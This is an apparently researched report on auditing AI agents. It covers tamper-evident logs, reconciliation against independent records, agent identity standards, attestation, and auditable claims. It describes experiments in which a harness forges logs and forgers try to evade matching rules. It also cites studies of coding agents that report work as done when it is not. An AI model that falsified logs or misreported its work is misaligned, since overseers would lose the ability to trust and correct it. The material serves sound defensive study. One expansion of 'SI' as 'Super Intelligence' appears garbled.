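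In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach designed a log around a tree of this kind, assuming that its operator might cheat. Auditors ask the operator to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw earlier. An operator who had rewritten or removed old entries could not produce the second proof. In Crosby and Wallach's benchmarks, the system handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for agents, reports that Crosby and Wallach needed only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

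Tamper-evident logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds to intercept an agent's action before it ran and write a tamper-evident record of it. The organisational requirement is harder to meet, because someone outside has to keep old checkpoints and ask for the proofs.

### Integrity and completeness

All these techniques protect entries after a program has written them. If the harness never writes an entry for a deletion, the chain still has no gap, the signatures are valid and the checkpoint matches. An invented entry also gets a valid fingerprint. A hash chain therefore establishes neither occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, nor completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* borrows both terms from financial auditing.

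Designers of tamper-evident logs differ in how plainly they state this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal because its recorder protects only the events that reach it. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but that can be true only of decisions that its own software made and logged. A tool call that bypassed that software would leave no gap in the log's chain.

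Entries can also be left out when a log is exported. Oswal and Cadeddu note that an auditor may receive a batch in which every entry verifies but part of the log is missing. They therefore want every export to specify the period it covers and whether it is complete, and to be marked incomplete whenever the software cannot tell. They admit that their own software got this wrong at first.

### The Hearsay experiment

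*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this limit matters. A language model first read the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, quoting the file and line behind each verdict. It found that none of them kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three had an append-only log of their own. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

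For the main experiment, the researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent. They then modified aider to write a false log while it worked on programming tasks. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement the model had not generated. The sandbox kept a second log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model.

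The hash chain passed verification in every run, so it flagged none of the 28 faults. Comparing aider's log with the outside log flagged all 28.

The hash chain was bound to score zero because it covered whatever the harness wrote, true or false. The outside log's perfect score came from the test that Dai and colleagues call their easiest, since they knew in advance what was false. The experiment is still useful evidence against the claim that a hash chain proves an agent's log is accurate.

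Without a second record to compare, even careful readers could not reliably tell whether a log had been altered. In another test, the researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by a majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The researchers had refined the changes until they were hard to spot, so cruder tampering might be easier to notice.

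Logs can be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left tool calls out of the log in 19 of 28 unmodified runs, 37 of 412 calls in total. The researchers found the gaps only because they had the outside log. The harness had refused to run most of the missing calls, so those did no damage, but an auditor may well want to know what an agent attempted.

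### Comparing two records in both directions

Reconciliation means checking two records of the same events against each other. For the deletion agent, the second record could be the database's own log. A deletion that appears only in the database's log is an omission from the agent's log. If the agent's log contains a deletion that the database never carried out, the entry is false. An auditor who checks in only one direction will miss one of these two kinds of error. In the 28 aider runs, neither the check for omissions nor the check for invented statements found any of the errors the other was meant to detect.

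Dai and colleagues collect their second record where the harness calls the model and where it acts on its environment, because no harness can avoid doing either. A proxy that relays all model traffic stores every request and reply. The sandbox records every process the agent starts and every file it changes. A program then compares this record with the first, item by item.

They tested this on 84 new runs of three harnesses, with GPT-5.5 as the model, and fixed all the matching rules before the first run. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered ones. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these 37 logs contained a final tool output that the harness had never sent to the model. The number of false alarms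 fell to one after the researchers added exceptions for such cases, so a company that sets up reconciliation for a new harness should expect to spend some time on false alarms.

The overhead is modest. The software is about 230 lines long, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The second record needs 1.08 times the storage of the logs it checks. The version the researchers used kept a new copy whenever a harness rewrote its log file, and it needed 2.78 times the storage. The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond.

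Privacy may be a bigger problem, since a second copy of the model traffic also duplicates any personal data in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that the independent record contain only the fields the check needs, with limits on access and retention. This is hard to do when the check compares full texts, but it would suit a database or email gateway that needs to record only what it deleted or sent.

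### What reconciliation misses

The comparison cannot check text that neither the proxy nor the sandbox records. The harness does not send the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. The sandbox has only the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. One of the two alterations that the comparison missed in the 84-run test was to such an output. The comparison also does not cover the prompts that the harness itself writes, because no second system can confirm what they should contain.

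A forger who knows the rules can look for other gaps. The researchers gave a model the matching rules and the outside log and had it attempt 100 forgeries over two rounds. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same log, and all passed because the rules required only that the sentence appear in the outside log. After the first round, the researchers changed one line in a stricter version of the check to block this reuse. That version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

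A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the log, so the model traffic and the log agree. Dai and colleagues tested this by having the harness report failed software tests as passed. The exit codes recorded by the sandbox exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where it occurred. A separate log of processes would probably also have helped in the Hugging Face investigation, where the commands recorded in the tampered transcripts were not the ones that had run.

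Reconciliation cannot rule out an action that is missing from both logs. In the 84-run test, the proxy was the only way out of the sandbox, and no other connection succeeded. Few companies confine their agents so tightly, and an agent with a second route to the internet could act without leaving an entry in either log.

In *Hearsay*, the party that runs the sandbox also controls the outside log and could delete or rewrite it. The log is therefore independent of the harness, but it is independent of the company being audited only if someone else runs it. As a further check, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and they matched exactly. For two more harnesses tested later, the provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls. The provider's copies also cover only model traffic, so an outside record of a deletion or an email has to come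 from a party that handled the action, such as the database host or the recipient's mail provider.

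## Verifying which agent is acting and how it is configured

A second record of an agent's emails helps an auditor only if it correctly identifies the sender. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. In March, the mail gateway delivered four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contained only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that was not logged, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The auditor could not tell which of these had happened because the gateway recorded only the account.

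Identifying an agent involves three questions: which running copy made the request, which person or firm is responsible for it, and whether its model, tools and controls match its documentation. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a database can confirm that a request came from the company's deletion agent without detecting that someone switched the agent to a different model the night before.

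### What a shared account hides

Companies often give many agents one account, usually for convenience. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms that host many agents for each customer. An employee can create an agent for a chat channel or a code repository, but usually lacks the authority to set up credentials at the services the agent will use. All the customer's agents therefore share one credential, and the services cannot identify which agent took an action. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is exploratory and does not represent the company's position.

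Suppose ten agents share one database account and one of them starts deleting the wrong rows. The database administrator cannot tell which agent is responsible, and closing the account stops the other nine. The account must also have every permission that any of the ten needs, so each agent has more access than its task requires.

*Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent running under an employee's account can impersonate the employee and use all of the employee's access. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it later. For example, an employee could blame the agent for a disputed payment, and the bank's log would not show which of them made it.

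### How an agent gets its own credential

Cloud engineers already issue identities to workloads, their term for running programs. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply the same methods to agents. For the agent that deletes old customer records, the procedure could work like this:

1. The company's servers start the harness. A provisioning service, which issues credentials, collects facts about it, such as where it is running and which program file it started from.
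2. The service compares these facts with the company's rules. If they match, it signs a short-lived credential that ties the agent's identifier to a public key. The harness holds the matching private key.
3. The harness connects to the database. In a procedure called mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the private key for it.
4. The database checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time, reads the identifier and looks up what this agent may do.
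5. Before the credential expires, the provisioning service repeats its checks and issues a new one.

A stolen copy of the certificate is useless without the private key. An API key, a fixed secret string that a program sends with each request, lacks this protection because anyone who has the string can use it. Railway, for example, accepted the PocketOS agent's deletion because the agent had found a valid token in a file. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. They also forbid giving the language model access to any credentials, so that prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or email) cannot trick it into revealing them.

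Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen credential. The example credential in Carleton's draft is valid for five minutes. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing new credentials for it, and the agent loses access when its existing credentials and access tokens expire. Carleton's design does not yet require an agent to prove that it holds a private key, so a thief could still use a copied credential within those five minutes.

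Many companies place a proxy or load balancer in front of their services. The mutual TLS connection ends there, so the database may receive the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the harness sign each request as well, because the signature can pass through the proxy. An attacker who captures a signed request might send it again, so each signature needs a short lifetime, a named recipient and a unique number that the service accepts only once.

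### The AIMS draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. By September 2026, its working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The draft uses "AIMS" to mean the whole set of functions that manage an agent's identity and permissions. It is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

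AIMS mostly combines existing standards. *Assembly Required*, written for IDPro by one of AIMS's authors, argues that the industry already had the standards it needed but lacked a guide to combining them. New proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and even the basic idea of a workload identity.

According to the July text, every agent must have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists. Credentials, provisioning, authentication, authorisation and monitoring build on the identifier in layers, while policy and compliance apply to all of them. When an agent acts for a user, its access token contains the agent's identifier in one field and the user's in another, so a service can log both. Audit records must be tamper-evident, and a service that learns a permission has been withdrawn must stop accepting it without undue delay.

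The AIMS draft lets each company decide almost entirely what to check before issuing a credential. The checks can include evidence from secure hardware, fingerprints of the software, or simply the operator's own assertion. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft but issue credentials that offer very different assurance, so a service that accepts an outside agent should ask what the issuer checked. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that the draft's minimum audit record includes the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

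AIMS also treats the agent as a workload, which may be too coarse a unit for an investigation. Chan and colleagues define an agent instance by its user, interaction history, tools and memory, and note that several instances can share the same hardware. If one harness process handles fifty conversations under one identifier, investigators can use the database log to identify the process but not the conversation that led to a deletion. They would need a session number in the log as well.

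Names do not reliably identify agents. Carleton's draft requires a permanent identifier that the platform never reuses, and keeps the readable name in a separate field. Without such an identifier, if a company retired its "Records Agent" and gave a new agent the same name, its log could attribute the old agent's deletions to the new one.

### NIST's project and the evidence on adoption

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how organisations use agents, which standards they follow, and how to identify, authorise and audit agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the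 description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. Identiverse describes a planned demonstration project, but on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), NIST still calls the project "potential" and asks whether a demonstration would be the best approach. Companies can therefore draw on NIST's advice but do not yet have a tested NIST design for agent identity.

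Figures on how many agents have their own identity are scarce. *IETF AIMS*, a developer's blog post from IAMDevBox, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. It found that 53% of the servers relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting programs limited access. This second-hand evidence suggests that older practices remain common, but it concerns the credentials that tool servers rely on rather than the identities of agents, so it cannot show how many agents share accounts.

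### Who answers for the agent

A credential can identify a program without identifying anyone who is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. One agent may be linked to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them. These links can provide evidence of who was involved, but a court would still have to decide who is liable.

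Services that require a login already link agents to their owners to some extent. However, many of these services identify users only by a pseudonym, and agents that deal directly with one another have no comparable system. An agent could label its messages with its owner's identity, but someone could remove the label, and the label would reveal the owner to everyone the agent contacts. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and disclose it when needed, much as an internet provider can identify a customer during a criminal investigation. They leave open who should be able to demand disclosure and on what grounds.

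Chan and colleagues expect online platforms to drive adoption of identity binding, because customers may prefer services with an identifiable person behind them and platforms want to stop fraudsters from creating thousands of fake accounts. But identity binding reduces anonymity, which can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and a leak from the intermediary would expose many people at once. They therefore think it is unsuitable for some uses of agents. The case for identity binding is stronger for an agent that makes payments than for one that helps someone read about an illness.

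They also propose agent IDs, which contain a unique identifier for each instance and can include its certificates and its owner's identity. An agent ID could link an agent's actions across several services, whereas an access token usually works with only one. It could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would help if an agent split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

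A website used by both agents and ordinary programs could not easily require agent IDs, since ordinary programs have none. A user can also avoid the requirement by giving the agent their own password. NIST warns that a business may then be unable to distinguish the agent from the customer. IDs also make an agent's activity easier to track, so if activity logs leak, attackers can learn which websites a valuable agent visits and plant hidden instructions there.

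### Certificates and attestation

A certificate describes an agent's properties. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could state, for example, which tools the agent can use, how much autonomy it has and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. Anyone checking a certificate must be able to verify its claims, confirm that they apply to the particular instance of the agent and find out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. A claim about tools is fairly easy to check, but a promise that the agent will never break a safety rule may be impossible to verify. Certifying an unverifiable promise would create false confidence.

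Certifiers can also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate, and a certifier that rarely checks does little to stop them from getting one.

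Attestation can replace some of this trust with technical evidence. The computer takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, starting with the code that boots the machine and continuing up to the harness. A protected chip signs the fingerprints with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A verifier, which may be run by the company or an outsider, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved versions. The verifier also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can reuse an old result. Anyone relying on the result must still trust the chip's manufacturer, the verifier and whoever approved the versions.

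*Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes using attestation as evidence of where an audit record came from. This would help against programs like the altered version of aider that wrote false logs in Dai and colleagues' study. The altered program's fingerprint would have differed from the original's, so the verifier could have rejected it.

Attestation would not have detected that SWE-agent left tool calls out of its log, because nobody had modified the program. An approved program with a fault still has the fingerprint the verifier expects. Attestation also does not detect when an approved agent follows instructions in a malicious email, because the email arrives after the measurement and does not change the program. If the model runs on another company's servers, measuring the harness does not show which model answered.

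Engineers have not settled how to combine attestation with identity. Attestation was a separate layer of AIMS in the draft the IETF (2026) circulated in February, but by July it had become one of several optional checks during provisioning. In April, the IETF working group's document list, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, included several individual drafts that proposed adding attestation to workload identities, but the group had not adopted any of them.

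### Signed and pinned tools

An agent's behaviour can change without any change to its harness or model. For example, a publisher who edits a tool's description changes the prompt the model receives. There is a similar risk with skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for particular kinds of task.

Version pinning restricts the agent to reviewed versions of its tools. The operator stores a fingerprint of the reviewed files, and the harness recalculates it each time it loads the files and refuses any that differ. A version number alone is weaker, because a publisher can replace the files and keep the number. Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone reviews them, so an operator who forgets about a pinned tool may be running a version with a known vulnerability.

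A publisher's digital signature allows a tool to be updated while still showing who issued the update, but it does not show that the tool is safe. Most of the security findings in Nian and colleagues' scan of agent projects concerned tool functions that accepted unchecked input from the model, and a tool with this flaw could still have a valid signature.

Tools on someone else's server are harder to pin because the harness can fingerprint the description the server sends, but not the program behind it. If the server's owner changes a search tool so that it also stores every query, the description and its fingerprint can stay the same. The operator therefore has to rely on a contract, on attestation from the server, or on limits to the data the agent may send.

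### Checking the deployed agent against its documentation

Suppose the company claims that the deletion agent it runs is the one in its documentation. The configuration file shows how someone set up the agent, but not which version ran on a given night. An auditor therefore compares the records from the run with the documented versions. The table shows an invented example, with shortened fingerprints. The approval gate in the last row holds a deletion until the database's owner agrees.

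| Component | Documented version | Record of the night's run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | June release | June release | Match |
| Harness | Fingerprint a9 | Fingerprint a9 | Match |
| Description of the deletion tool | Fingerprint 3f | Fingerprint 61 | Different |
| Approval gate | Version 5 | No entry | Unknown |

The mismatched tool description alone shows that the claim is false for this run. Even if the description had matched, the auditor could not have confirmed the claim, because the harness had not recorded which approval gate was in force. The agent may have done nothing wrong, since the difference could be just a corrected spelling mistake. But the company no longer knows whether its tests and reviews apply, because they covered the earlier text.

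The auditor also needs to know where the run record came from. If the harness reports its own version, a modified harness can report the approved one. The provisioning service could measure the components instead and include the results in the credential, which AIMS allows. The database could then log the configuration alongside each deletion. A change would show up only after the next measurement, so if the service measures the components each time it issues a credential, one that lasts five minutes gives much better evidence than one that lasts a month.

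The documentation may be too narrow for the comparison. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that NIST's draft templates for public AI documentation, published in July 2026, cover only datasets and models and leave complete systems to future work. A company could fill in every field without mentioning its approval gate, and an auditor would then have nothing to compare with that row of the table. Yue Zhao, the paper's first author, has asked NIST to add a question about what decides whether an action the model requests takes effect.

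## Verifying a claim about what the agent did

Suppose the firm with the document agent tells its clients that "a person approves every external email". An auditor who has the agent's log and knows which version was running still can't begin to check this, because the statement doesn't specify a period, define approval or identify the record that would settle a dispute. Approval could mean a click in the agent's chat window or one sign-off for a whole batch of documents. If the auditor finds an email that nobody seems to have approved, the firm can reply that the rule was different in March, or that someone agreed to it by phone.

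### From a statement to an auditable claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable if its maker settles four things before anyone reaches a verdict. The table shows these four things for the email claim. A grant here is a permission with a stated scope, issued by an authorisation server.

| Element | The email claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
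| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log (written by the agent), the grant log (the authorisation server) and the delivery log (the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | The conditions for each of three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable |

The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The paper adapts this scheme from financial assurance, where an accountant checks that suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before accepting the work. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this initial check, so an auditor would not go on to examine the logs.

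The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. One approval can cover several documents going to the same recipient, and the claim excludes emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email without breaching it. A client may have expected more from the original wording, but can now see what the firm is promising.

The auditor reaches one of three verdicts:

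- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records include every action covered by the claim, and every one of them complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

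Nian and colleagues' "undecidable" result concerned a single action with a missing field. A claim about a month of emails can also be undecidable because an entire email may be missing.

### Five states of evidence

The paper works through a hypothetical case with five states. In each state, the auditor has different evidence about the March claim.

| State | Records compared | Finding | Effect on the March claim |
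|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's tool list and approval settings | No record of any email | Undecidable |
| B | Agent, grant and delivery logs for email 19 | All three agree, so this email complied | Not enough for support |
| C | The same three logs for email 23 | The gateway delivered it, and a complete grant log contains no matching grant | Contradicted |
| D | The agent's log for email 31, with the grant log for that hour lost | Undecidable for this email | Not enough for support |
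| E | The agent's signed log and the delivery log | The gateway delivered four emails, but the agent logged three | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The settings in State A show that the agent is allowed to email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. That is useful to know, but the settings do not record what the agent sent.

In State B, the authorisation server logged an employee's approval at 10:02:11. The agent sent the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it a second later. The fingerprint that the gateway itself calculated for the attachment matched the approved one, so the agent had not swapped the file after the approval.

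Email 23 went to a press address. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under the employee's account, but P-7 requires a grant, and the authorisation server had issued none. The verdict means only that the firm broke the rule it claimed to follow, and the employee may well have wanted to send the email.

An auditor cannot tell from the surviving records whether email 31 was also a violation. They contain no grant for it, but the firm lost the grant log for that hour while moving its storage, and the grant may have been in it. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. If the missing hour had come shortly before email 23, the loss could also have undermined the finding in State C, because a grant issued in that hour might have covered the email.

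State E is the case from the previous section, where several explanations fit the extra email. The paper suggests that the gateway should record the program that sent each message, as well as the account.

### Why one exception is enough

Suppose that in March the gateway delivered 200 emails covered by the claim, and 199 of them match valid grants. The claim is false if the remaining email is like email 23, and undecidable if it is like email 31. Even if all 200 match, the auditor still needs evidence that the agent sent no others.

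The word "every" creates this imbalance. One authenticated email with no match in a complete grant log contradicts the claim. Supporting it requires a match for each email and a reason to believe the list of emails is complete.

The scheme is stricter than ordinary auditing because it leaves out sampling and materiality, the judgement of whether an error is large enough to matter. A firm with one unapproved email therefore gets the same verdict as a firm with 200. A claim that people approved at least 99% of the emails might be more informative to clients, but the auditor would still need a trustworthy total to calculate the percentage.

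### Two histories behind one log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also proves that some records can never support a claim. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each under a valid grant. In the other, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log.

The agent's log is the same in both histories. An auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in both, because nothing in front of them differs:

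`if R(history 1) = R(history 2), then V(R(history 1)) = V(R(history 2))`

R stands for the records the auditor reads and V for the verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A decision rule that never returns either of these verdicts falsely must therefore return "undecidable".

The delivery log distinguishes the two histories because it contains *c* only in the second. That entry shows that the agent sent the email. The auditor then needs the complete grant log to show that no grant covered the email.

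The same reasoning applies to any log in which the agent could omit a violation without changing an independent record. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, as the *Hearsay* experiment found for hash chains.

If an approval for an email appears only in the agent's log, that log could look the same even if nobody had approved the email. Verifying the approval therefore requires a record kept independently of the agent, and that record must include the details that the policy makes a condition of approval. If it omitted the recipient, an approval to email the lawyer would look the same as an approval to email a newspaper.

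*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a later paper on what decision records must preserve, relies on this result. Its author keeps records of changes in public registries, and each record lists the claims it supports and those it does not. A firm could do the same with its agent's log, for instance by stating in every export that the log cannot show that it is complete.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. This is optimistic, since some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained commands that had not run. If the agent or team could also invent actions, more histories would fit the same records, so claims would be no easier to support and some would be harder to contradict. In State C, for example, the auditor relies partly on the agent's own log entry to establish that the agent, and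 not an employee using the same account, sent email 23, and that entry could be invented.

The independent writers must also be accurate and outside the control of the agent's team. In the example, the firm's IT department exports the delivery log and its identity team exports the grant log. Both may be independent of the agent's team, but they still belong to the firm. The gateway log also cannot be relied on as a complete list if the agent can send files through a webmail site.

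Another assumption is that any approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's owner. This fails if the agent works inside an employee's browser and can click "approve" itself.

Nobody has yet tried the method on a real deployment. The paper outlines a test in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records and then delete fields, entries or the whole independent log. They would count correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" results and false accusations, and time each check. A trial on real claims would also be useful, because the old agent logs that Shah and Kathrotia describe rarely recorded approvals, so "undecidable" may be the usual verdict.

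### Conditions before and after an action

An agent can follow every rule and still do the job badly, so verifying a result means comparing the outcome with the request. One way to do this is to write down the conditions that must hold before and after each action.

ElBendary builds an architecture around such conditions. An agent proposes a plan, and a separate verifier checks that the starting conditions hold. After the agent acts, a verifier checks the outcome and compares the plan with the log. For the agent that deletes old customer records, the first check could confirm that each selected account is past the cut-off date and that a backup exists. The second could compare the number of deleted rows with the number the owner approved. In the earlier example, it would have shown that the agent deleted 1,310 rows when the owner had approved 1,204.

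If a check runs after an agent has deleted database rows, the rows are already gone unless the database holds the deletion as provisional until the check passes, which many databases can do. Nobody can recall a delivered email, so the most important checks on an email have to happen before the agent sends it.

ElBendary writes the conditions for each operation into a contract and assigns one verifier to each contract. The verifier identifies its contract by fingerprint, and a mismatch goes to a person. The verifier must be an ordinary program when it checks structural conditions, such as an output's format, because a language model might follow instructions hidden in the material it is checking. ElBendary gives the example of a résumé that tells the screening agent to ignore its criteria.

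The design has not been tested in practice, and it depends on logs that the agents cannot alter. It also misses errors that its contracts don't cover, as ElBendary acknowledges. If a contract covers the number of deleted rows but not their dates, an agent that deleted exactly 1,204 of the wrong accounts would still pass.

### Tests and completion reports

Programmers usually check a result by running tests, and coding agents often cite passing tests as evidence that they have finished. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agents' reports with the records of the work behind them. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim conflicted with the records or went beyond what they established. One author labelled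 the claims and another checked the labels.

The agents in these cases often ran real tests, but the results were not evidence for what they claimed. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that its fix was running and healthy, but the healthy result came from the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

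A correct conclusion can also rest on wrong facts. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an experiment in which all 122 verdicts that coding agents delivered were correct, yet sixteen responses misreported facts and eleven others went beyond the permitted scope. Someone who checks only the final verdict would miss these errors, and another agent might later build on them.

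A checker has to examine the work itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed an interrupted job and found a nearly finished task list but no changes to the code. It ticked off the remaining steps and declared the job complete without changing anything. To check a list item stating that a service rejects invalid input, the guide recommends sending the service some invalid input and observing whether it is rejected.

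Reports of failure seem more trustworthy than reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but people with limited time should probably check claims of success first.

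### Separate verifier agents

People can't check every report an agent writes, so developers are using other models to do it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, and gave it a list of common discrepancies to look for. It reads the report and the earlier records, but nothing the user or agent wrote afterwards.

FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of its warnings were correct. The same model, asked only to find unfaithful claims, caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of its warnings were correct, so specific instructions clearly helped. However, these scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, and the detector might agree less often with another team's. One false alarm concerned a file that a standard installation command normally creates. The detector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the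 file existed, while the researchers accepted the successful command as sufficient evidence.

A verifier also needs evidence of the whole result. *Coati* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps, and a separate audit that checks the agent's claims to have finished. In one run, the task was to hide every listing marked "Sold". The agent hid one of six and claimed completion. The audit examined the final screen and accepted the claim, because the other five listings were further down the page. In another run, the agent succeeded, but the audit rejected its claim three times because no single screen showed all six listings. Giving the audit a record of each step, including whether the agent had reached the end of the list, solved the problem.

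Without the audit, 9 of the phone agent's 112 claims of completion were false (8.0%). With it, 16 of 299 accepted claims were false (5.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. The 61 claims the audit rejected are better evidence of its value, because the agent went on to complete 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. In an earlier trial, two audits timed out and the system reported the tasks as done. It now labels such tasks "unverified".

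### How often agents check their own work

Two Intel researchers measured how often a coding agent's work ended without any check (Khan and K S, 2026, *Soei*). They used 45 sessions that one of them had recorded with Microsoft's VS Code Copilot between April and October 2026. The sessions contained 893 episodes in which the agent edited code, each running from one human request to the next. An episode counted as verified if the agent did any check after its last edit, such as running a test, running the changed program or viewing the page in a browser.

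A rule-based program labelled 224 episodes (25.1%) as unverified. Khan then inspected 30 episodes with each label. The program had been right about 25 of the "unverified" episodes (83.3%) and wrong about one of the "verified" episodes (3.3%). The researchers used these rates to correct the estimate:

`0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234`

An estimated 23.4% of episodes in which the agent changed code ended unverified (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent marked 322 to-do items as done after editing code for them, and for 186 of these (57.8%) it ran no check between editing the code and marking the item as done. Formal tests made up 4.5% of its checks, and it more often ran the program it had changed.

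The figure depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the program, which missed several informal kinds of check, put the unverified share at 42.1%. The final version counts a check even if it failed, so some "verified" episodes may have ended with broken code. On the other hand, it can't detect tests that the developer ran by hand. The data come from one person using one product, and the researchers present them as a pilot, not an estimate for agents in general. They cite *AgentLens*, a study of a different coding agent, in which 10.7% of successful benchmark runs had missing checks or related faults such as blind retries.

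### Rules that need judgement

A program can easily compare an approval time with a sending time, but some rules are harder for it to check. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) call a condition objective if a program can decide it from the log or by calculation, and subjective if it requires a person.

One of their examples is a privacy rule for hospitals. A hospital may send a patient's information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented:

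`(doctor AND treatment) OR consent`

Their method marks each condition as true, false or unknown. If the log contains the patient's consent, the program can approve the message immediately. If the patient did not consent and the recipient is the patient's doctor, the rule shrinks to one question, whether the purpose counts as treatment, and the program passes it to a person. If the log of consents may be incomplete, consent remains unknown and stays in the rule until someone finds the missing information. The researchers prove that the shortened rule always gives the same answer as the original once the missing information arrives.

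They applied the method to the 84 clauses in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that govern sending information. They estimated that a program could decide every condition in 17 of them, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Most clauses therefore needed some human judgement, but often for only a small share of their conditions.

The rules for agents divide in much the same way:

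| Rule | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attachment before the agent sends it | Recipient, fingerprint and time of the grant | Nothing, if the records are complete |
| Delete only accounts more than seven years old | The date in each account | Whether an account with no date counts as old |
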